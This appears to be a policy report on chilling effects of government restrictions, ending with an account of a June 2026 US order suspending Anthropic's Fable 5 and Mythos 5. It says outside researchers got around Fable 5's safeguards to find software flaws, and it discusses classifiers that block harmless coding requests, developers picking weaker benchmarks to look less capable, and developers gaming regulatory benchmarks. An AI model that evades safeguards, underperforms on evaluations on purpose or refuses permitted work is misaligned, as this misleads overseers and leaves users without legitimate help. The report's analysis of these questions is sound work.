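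However, Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney showed in 1995 that models of this kind too often indicate manipulation in companies with unusually good or bad results, and industries that ask for protection from imports are often having a bad year. The companies were also seeking a benefit, while AI developers would be trying to avoid a restriction. The import-protection study does suggest that managers can make their companies look weaker when officials are watching, without changing what the companies produce. An AI developer could do the same by choosing less impressive benchmarks, but this would hurt its business more if investors and customers believed the results.

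### Scientists whose grants came under attack

In 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for research on sexual behaviour. His proposal failed by two votes. A few months later, a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, which the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative lobbying group, had compiled. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and cancelled none.

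For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists two to three years later, then surveyed all 162 researchers involved, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their applications. One scientist who studied sex workers now described them as "women at risk". Seven percent reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four people changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, including one who left academic research.

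About three times as many scientists changed their wording as gave up a study. Most considered the new wording cosmetic, and NIH staff often recommended it. But some said it made innovative work harder to find, and one said that following the staff's advice could mean doing a different project.

About 10% of the researchers felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some said the attack made them more determined to finish and publish their research, but they censored themselves too. A developer's public defiance would therefore be weak evidence that it hadn't become more cautious.

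Kempner accepts that her study can't show that the controversy caused these changes. She relied on people's memories and had no comparison group of scientists whose grants hadn't been on the list. Those who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic, so the bias could go either way. Even if none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped a study, the 17% of respondents who said they had would still make up almost 9% of the whole group, assuming they described their motives correctly.

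Her results also show that restraint can make its own extent hard to measure. A keyword search of the NIH's database would normally show whether it was funding less research on sexuality, but the scientists had removed the keywords. Counting dangerous-sounding terms in system cards would have the same problem if developers began to describe the same capabilities in milder language.

Surveys of security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, have similar limits. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, published in 2016 by a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, drew on answers from more than 400 researchers. About 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92% said they generally did coordinate their disclosures in some way. Most of these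 researchers were therefore worried about the law but still coordinated their disclosures. They had also chosen to take part in the survey, and much of the legal threat they faced came from software companies, not the government.

### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

Counting what people do avoids relying on their memory. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that revealed the agency's mass surveillance. If the news frightened people away from lawful reading, fewer of them should have looked up terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested this with 48 articles matched to terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "Hamas". People viewed these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

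Average monthly views fell about 19%, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after. This comparison could be misleading if traffic was already changing, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The gap between the lines measures the immediate effect, and the difference in their slopes measures any lasting change. He found an immediate drop of 995,085 views, more than 30% of May's total.

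Traffic was unusually high in two months because fighting in Gaza had sent readers to the Hamas article, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article. The immediate drop shrank to just under 25%. In the original analysis, traffic had kept growing after June 2013 with no significant change in trend. With the Hamas article removed, the trend reversed, from growth of about 41,000 views a month before June 2013 to a decline of about 26,000 a month afterward. Penney had good reason to remove the article, but the lasting effect is much less certain than the immediate one because the evidence for it depends on excluding one article out of 48.

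An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker provides some independent support for an immediate effect. It found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures. This drop is far smaller than Penney's estimate, although the two studies measured different activities.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a mostly favourable review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out another weakness in Penney's data. He counted only desktop visits at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a gradual decline, but it less easily explains a sudden drop in one month.

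The strongest criticism came in a lawsuit against the NSA, in which Wikipedia's parent foundation used Penney's findings. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that Penney had set June 2013 as the date of the change in his model instead of estimating the date from the data. A model built this way can attribute an earlier decline to the disclosures. Of the 48 articles, 35 had reached their highest traffic before May 2013, and only two peaked in May. Salzberg also argued that the comparison articles were unsuitable because their traffic had behaved differently even before June. When he added data from July 2015 to November 2018, he found no long-term decline.

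Some of this criticism is stronger than the rest. Counting peaks doesn't rule out a chill, since an article that peaked in 2012 because of a news story could still have lost readers in June 2013. Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell within the model's 95% confidence band, but such a band normally shows the uncertainty about the average trend and need not contain 95% of the individual months. His objection to the assumed date is more serious. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and traffic would have fallen as interest faded even if Snowden had stayed silent.

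In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that Salzberg had highlighted articles that few people would be afraid to read, such as those on Pakistan and Nigeria. In a survey of 415 internet users, the most sensitive topics were improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Traffic to all four articles rose until June 2013 and then dropped significantly, which is consistent with a chilling effect. However, news events such as bombings can also raise traffic to these articles. In April 2013, the month of a deadly explosion at a Texas fertiliser plant, the ammonium nitrate article had 138,363 views, nearly three times the average for March and May. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found a drop.

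The lawsuit ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. The statistical dispute remains open. A sudden drop seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain and there is only weak evidence that it lasted.

Penney's result applies poorly to AI companies, because a reader loses almost nothing by skipping an encyclopedia article, whereas a developer that skips a launch may lose millions of dollars. The dispute over the result is more instructive, because it shows how hard it is to isolate a chilling effect. Penney had 32 months of data and millions of page views, and a single news event could still account for part of his result. Isolating the effect in AI releases would probably be harder, since each frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and other things that affect releases, such as new safety tests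 or a rival's launch, happen all the time.

### Export controls on software

The United States had restricted software exports on national security grounds long before the June order. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it. Many therefore made two versions of each product. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and offered one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have to try up to 2⁸⁸ times as many to break the American version. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using ordinary research computers.

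The encryption export controls had a chilling effect in the American market, where strong encryption was legal. Companies that sold a weaker browser abroad were complying with the rule. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reported in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that the controls had also made strong encryption less available to Americans. Some companies sold the weaker version everywhere to avoid the expense of two versions. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June when it could not separate foreign users from American ones, although it had hours to decide and the software companies had years.

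The controls affected researchers too. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in early 2000 before the court ruled. A court dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. Bernstein helped change the policy, but his case produced no binding appeals decision that an AI developer could rely on.

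Software continued to support the weak encryption after the rule that produced it ended. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using these instead of strong ones. They named the flaw FREAK. There is no count of delayed products or comparison group for this episode, so it can't show how common the chill was. It does show that companies' adjustments to a restriction can remain in use long after the restriction ends.

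In May 2015, BIS proposed to control exports of "intrusion software", meaning tools that get past a computer's defences. The proposal was meant to carry out a 2013 agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Security researchers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Many feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw, or even to discuss it within an international company. BIS withdrew the proposal to revise it that summer, and the United States later negotiated exemptions for defensive work.

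The best-known disruption was to Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that pays researchers to break into phones and reports the flaws to the manufacturers. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running the contest in Tokyo that November. The company cited the difficulty of getting licences quickly enough in countries that belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, though people sometimes blame the proposed American rule. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said Japan's version of the controls was vague and cumbersome, whereas Canada's had been clear enough to hold a contest there earlier in the year. The contest returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a new sponsor, Trend Micro.

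The same company reacted differently to two countries' versions of the same agreement, which supports the theory that vagueness matters. But this is only one contest, and the explanation comes from people who opposed the controls. A British student, Grant Willcox, also removed some attack code from his published dissertation in 2015. He cited the Wassenaar controls, but his university's ethics rules were another reason.

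### AI products delayed in the European Union

The most direct precedents come from AI companies. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Since then, several companies have released AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, or not at all.

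No one seems to have counted these delays systematically. A count would need to include products that arrived on time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, because a list of delays alone can't show whether delays are common. The best-documented cases give some idea of why products were delayed.

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had said in June that Google hadn't given it enough information, and Google made changes before the launch. This looks more like wanted deterrence, or at least ordinary regulation, than a chilling effect. Bard was also unavailable in Canada for several more months, so European law can't fully explain where Google chose to launch.

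Meta's case fits the theory of a chilling effect better. In July 2024, the company said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It still offered a text-only model there, and it planned to release the multimodal models in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same as the EU's. This suggests that Meta was worried about how regulators would apply the law as well as its wording. But Meta was also campaigning for looser European rules, and withholding a product can put pressure on politicians.

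Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products, and said that complying could weaken users' privacy and security. Translation can't explain the delay, because iPhone users in Ireland had to wait until the spring of 2025 for features that Apple had launched in Britain in December 2024. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said Apple had in effect admitted that the features would harm competition. If she was right, the law deterred anticompetitive conduct, as intended.

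These cases involve the kind of company and product this report covers, and they show that AI developers will forgo a large market for months because of legal risk. They are less informative about the United States, because a company that skips the EU can still sell its model in the rest of the world, while an American developer that holds back at home loses its main market. The European rules are also published, and most of the disputes concerned privacy or competition rather than dangerous capabilities.

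### Where the findings agree and conflict

Changes in presentation appear to be more common than abandoned work. The scientists Kempner studied changed their wording about three times as often as they dropped a study, and the companies Jones studied changed their accounts but not their factories. If AI developers behave similarly, the first signs of a chilling effect would appear in launch announcements and system cards, before any model was withdrawn. Some of the firms Gross studied are a partial exception because they left whole fields of research, but they had received actual orders, not just threats.

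The findings conflict on how long the effects last. Firms in Gross's study avoided the affected fields for at least 15 years, and export-grade encryption survived for about as long after the rules changed. By contrast, the hacking contest returned after a year, and Salzberg found no lasting decline in Wikipedia traffic. A likely explanation is that some activities are harder to resume than others. A reader can return to an article at any time, whereas a firm that has dismissed its radar engineers can't easily resume radar research. A developer could therefore reverse a staged release within weeks, but the loss from closing a research programme might persist after the government changed its policy.

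The studies also conflict on whether dependence on the government makes people more cautious. The scientists Kempner studied depended on federal grants and censored themselves to keep them. The contractors Gross studied also depended on the government but kept patenting. This may be because the wartime government wanted the inventions it was hiding, while the scientists' critics wanted the research to stop. By that reasoning, a developer would hold back less if the government was also buying the model it might restrict, and more if officials wanted the model gone.

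Several results are null or close to it. Gross found no detectable effect on war contractors and no significant effect on large firms. Jones found no effect outside the year of the investigation, and Penney found no change in the long-term trend when he included the Hamas article. Null results are probably underreported, since journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

| Study or case | Threat | What was counted | Size of effect | Closeness to the AI case |
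|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Secrecy orders on patents, 1940–45 | Firms still patenting in a field after the war | 27 points lower if all applications were secret; none detected for war contractors | Fairly close, but covers only firms that received orders |
| Jones | Import investigations in the 1980s | Unexplained accruals at 23 companies | Lower reported profits in the year of the investigation only | Moderate: large companies, but seeking a benefit |
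| Kempner | Attacks on research grants, 2003 | Scientists' own accounts | 51% changed wording; 17% dropped studies | Moderate: a threat without a penalty, but individuals |
| Security researcher survey | Legal action over disclosing flaws | Stated attitudes and habits | 60% said it might deter them; 92% generally coordinated disclosure | Moderate: similar work, but mostly private threats |
| Penney | Surveillance revealed in 2013 | Views of 48 Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop of 25–30%, disputed | Distant: readers with little to lose |
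| Encryption controls | Export licences in the 1990s | No systematic count | Weaker products abroad and, in some cases, at home | Close in law, but the rules were known in advance |
| Intrusion software controls | Export licences, 2013–15 | No systematic count | One contest cancelled for a year; one dissertation cut | Close in subject, but very few cases |
| EU product delays | Privacy and competition law since 2023 | No systematic count | Delays of about four months or more in the best-known cases | Same industry, but companies could still sell elsewhere |

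## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic lost every market for its two newest models within hours, whereas companies that held a product back from the EU could still sell it everywhere else. Anthropic made several changes to win its markets back. The episode is the most detailed record so far of what a frontier developer does when the government restricts its models. It is weaker evidence about developers that only fear a restriction, because Anthropic was responding to an actual order.

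### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government the date several times and officials had not objected. In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the launch. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites several sources who say officials had made clear that this release would be the first test of the June executive order. Both accounts can be true, since officials may have accepted the launch while expecting Anthropic to cooperate if a problem appeared.

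Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from companies other than Anthropic. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

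Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that cited a national security threat, without details, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns, while one close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything. Whichever account is right, officials wanted the models withdrawn, and both were still online in the late afternoon.

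Anthropic appears to have launched the models without any objection from the government, rather than taking the known risk of ignoring a request to wait. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first report of the order, cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. That could describe a request before the launch, but the fuller account that Axios published the next day puts the request on 12 June, when the models had been available for three days.

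The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. By about 10 p.m., all users had lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Disabling the models for everyone was the only safe way to comply, because Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign nationals. Even a login check would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which can pass on requests from employees of any nationality.

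Officials probably expected this. Transformer argues that they wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used export controls to do so. The 90-minute demand supports this reading because it concerned the models as a whole, not just foreign users. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Any developer that sells a model online to the public may therefore lose as much from a ban on foreign users as from a ban on all users.

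### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at the time said officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so if the accounts were accurate, the government was asking for something Anthropic couldn't deliver.

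The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" and let the company restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Foreign partners had to wait. The EU, for instance, had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

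On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, and customers of the big cloud companies got it back soon after. The approved American organisations had been without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the public had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The word "approve" fits poorly with the administration's executive order, which disclaims any preclearance requirement. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a model as capable as Fable 5 needs approval in practice.

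### How dangerous was the flaw?

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Other officials emphasized the jailbreak. A person familiar with the matter mentioned suspicions that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). There is little public evidence for that claim, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

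Distrust had also been growing since the spring. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos Preview, an earlier model offered only to selected partners. The administration approved the list, then learned that about 50 more organisations had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes from the same report that Amazon's finding was the last straw. If so, the jailbreak mainly affected the timing of the government's action.

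Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models.

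Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her opinion is useful because she doesn't work for Anthropic, though Anthropic gave her the report.

These tests are good evidence that the results Amazon reported were harmless, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was, because the same method might have produced something worse on harder targets. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set that model apart. They disagree mainly about which abilities the jailbreak could expose, and neither side has published results that would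 settle this.

Both sides cite the same experts, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jeffrey Kessler, who credited CAISI with the government's evaluation, told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two claims are compatible, since safeguards can be the best in the industry and still be too weak for a model that is very good at hacking.

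Some officials seemed to object to Anthropic's attitude as much as to its model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. This suggests that a developer could avoid an order by cooperating more, even with an equally capable model.

### What changed when the models returned

According to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic is no longer under the order, but the threat of renewed controls still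 backs the agreement.

The most visible change was a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trained it with the government's help and says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, the user gets an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8.

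Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, and even a low error rate could affect many people. Suppose, using invented figures, that users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the reported jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99% of the jailbreak requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 99 jailbreaks and interrupt about 10,000 harmless tasks a day. Those interruptions may still be worthwhile if one of the 99 could have crippled a bank, but not if a weaker model would have given the same answer.

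The classifier was almost certainly a condition of the models' return, though Lutnick's three points don't mention it by name. Officials had demanded a fix from the beginning, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the new safeguards as part of the agreement. By Anthropic's account, the government's insistence is the reason it now blocks work it considers harmless. This is better described as the result of an actual order than as a chilling effect, though it resembles one. If the government was right about the danger, the blocking improves safety.

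Anthropic said on 30 June that it would keep refining the classifier to make fewer mistakes. How much it does so could be better evidence of whether it fears another order than the classifier itself. A company with that fear might leave the classifier too strict, because officials are more likely to notice one missed attack than thousands of programmers frustrated by needless blocks.

Anthropic also made four broader commitments:

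- **Access before release.** For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the government will get expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the government's testers.
- **Faster reporting.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell officials about them. It will also show them its reports on threats before it publishes them.
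- **Joint research.** The company will create teams to work on the government's priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and competitors on voluntary security and evaluation standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. It had also been cautious before the order. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, and it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Users were complaining about the blocked requests before 12 June.

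| Change | Among the terms Lutnick listed? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Not by name, but it addresses a security risk | Compliance |
| Reports of malicious activity | Yes | Compliance |
| Reports of jailbreaks that nobody has misused | Not clearly | Some of each |
| Earlier government access to future models | Partly, as cooperation on protocols | Some of each |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | No | Anticipating the next order, or goodwill |
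| Round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports | No | Anticipating the next order |

The division is uncertain because officials may have asked for things that Lutnick didn't list. Still, it is hard to see why the terms would have required Anthropic to give the government computing power. The round-the-clock monitoring looks most like a precaution against another order. In June, the Treasury secretary heard about a jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, and Anthropic had only hours to respond. A team that watches for reports at all times makes Anthropic more likely to have a fix ready before officials call.

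Anthropic had other reasons to improve relations with the government. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off. So even the changes that go beyond the terms may reflect a wish to reassure investors as well as fear of officials. Another change, a limit on how much subscribers could use Fable 5, may have been unrelated to the government.

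### The dispute over the order

The best-organised opposition came from people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, started an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed it, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Google. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Some signatories may have wanted the models for their own companies, but they also know a lot about how defenders find and fix flaws.

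Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5. Only selected partners had it, and they used it to repair their own systems. The reported jailbreak was of Fable 5, so it doesn't explain why a vetted American company should lose Mythos 5 for two weeks. Concern about the partners explains it better, but officials could have removed any partners they distrusted one at a time, as they had with the telecommunications company.

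Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order arbitrary in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) and said it undermined the administration's own programme for exporting American AI. Transformer agreed that the decision was arbitrary, because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold, but thought that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. Chatham House criticized the policy's volatility and the loss of access for allies. The Center for American Progress objected to what it saw as licensing without a law.

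An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the level set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Officials hadn't published this rough criterion before the launch, so Anthropic could not have known how it would apply to a jailbreak.

The security expert Bruce Schneier made a different objection in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026). He thought the order wouldn't help because capabilities are advancing everywhere. A company in Prague had reproduced the few hacking abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model and a better "harness", the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. Schneier expected other frontier developers to catch up within a few months and open-source models within a year, so a ban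 could only briefly delay the spread of these capabilities. His objection would also apply to a ban with a fair procedure and published reasons.

However, Schneier also observed that Fable 5 requires much less expertise from its user than earlier models. This helps the government's case. An expert may be able to get the same results from a weaker model with a good harness, but less skilled attackers, who are far more numerous, may not. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this point, because it tested what those models could do, not how much skill an attacker would need to get a useful result.

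The case for the order is mainly that officials had little time to act. Several companies had contacted them within a day, and the government could not check Anthropic's reassurances in an afternoon. Anthropic could always switch the models back on, but nobody could have undone the damage if a jailbreak had spread over the weekend for a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software. Nolan relays Politico's reporting that senior officials said they used export controls only as a last resort, after hours of asking for cooperation.

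This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days, but a much weaker one for 18 days without detailed written reasons. By the second week, officials had had time to test the jailbreak, compare Fable 5 with other models and tell Anthropic what they needed. The official had told Axios that the delay was meant to give the government time to protect its own systems. It might still have been worthwhile if the government used the time that way, but it has published nothing to show that it did.

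The order's defenders became less united. David Sacks, who had blamed Anthropic for the dispute, warned in late June that the country would deviate from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. By then, the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### What could replace such orders

Anthropic wants the government's power to block a model to be set out in a statute. It asked for a process "grounded in technical facts" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and added on 30 June that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a statute would also suit Anthropic commercially, since the June order applied only to Anthropic.

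A statute could deal with emergencies by separating the power to suspend a model from the power to keep it suspended. For example, Congress could let officials suspend a model for 72 hours without giving evidence, then require written reasons. Under such a rule, officials could still have acted on a Friday evening, but Anthropic would have received the government's evidence by 15 June and could have answered with its tests of weaker models.

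Representative Sam Liccardo's office published a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised important questions for American AI. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but also told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

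A shared severity scale would address a narrower problem, which is that companies and officials have no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
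- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same, and low on breadth, because it unlocked only one kind of behaviour. If officials were right that it unlocked the model's full abilities, it would score high on both. The scale wouldn't have settled who was right in June, but it would have shown both sides which tests to run.

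The draft also has weaknesses. It measures capability gain relative to existing tools, so a jailbreak's score falls as other models improve, even if the damage it could do stays the same. That makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could use another, but it could hide a growing danger across the industry. The draft doesn't specify a score at which the government should act. The companies writing it also make the models it would be used to judge. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that developers might try to game any benchmarks that regulation relied on.

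Judicial review would let a company challenge a restriction in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But a court would rarely finish a case within 18 days, so review might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. Its main benefit would come earlier, while officials are making the decision, because those who expect to defend it before a judge have a reason to collect and record evidence. The statute proposed in War on the Rocks includes judicial review.

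Congress also has bills before it, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The June case suggests questions to ask about any such bill: how quickly officials must explain a suspension, whether they can suspend a model only for foreigners, and whether a company can appeal while still losing customers.

Some critics favor other measures. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits on access concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and that the government should spend more on repairing vulnerable systems. It notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the civilian cybersecurity agency. Schneier wants public funding for open-source models and harnesses. These proposals could reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but they don't address how an official should respond to a report of a serious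 jailbreak.

### What other developers could learn from it

Anthropic's rivals are in the position of the wartime firms that knew about the secrecy orders but never received one, a group Gross couldn't observe. The rivals' response probably depends on why they think the government acted.

If other developers think the government acted because Anthropic's model was too capable, they have a reason to hold back only models near or above the level of Mythos. If they think it acted because Anthropic resisted, they can keep building such models as long as they agree quickly to officials' requests. One person told Axios that the ultimate effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House". If they think the order was about Anthropic's long feud with the administration, which had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, those on better terms with officials have little reason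 to change anything.

The order could also affect how much developers tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage them from being open about their models, according to Nolan. Anthropic instead promised officials more access, but it was already under scrutiny and needed their consent to get its models back. A developer that has never received an order might decide that it is safer to tell officials less.

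The suspension could also reduce outside testing. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a partner, yet its test result helped to take Anthropic's best models off the market. Other developers might respond by letting fewer outsiders test their models, or by asking testers to report only to them. Anthropic invited more testing, through a new programme in which security researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme should improve safety, and it makes Anthropic more likely to learn of a flaw before the White House does.

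OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order fits more than one of these explanations. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a confrontation, or it may have agreed with officials that the model needed care. Because the government had asked, the decision is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done unprompted. The evidence for a chilling effect would be better if a developer had planned a general release of a harmless model and then restricted it before any official asked.

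## Staged releases and restricted access since the June order

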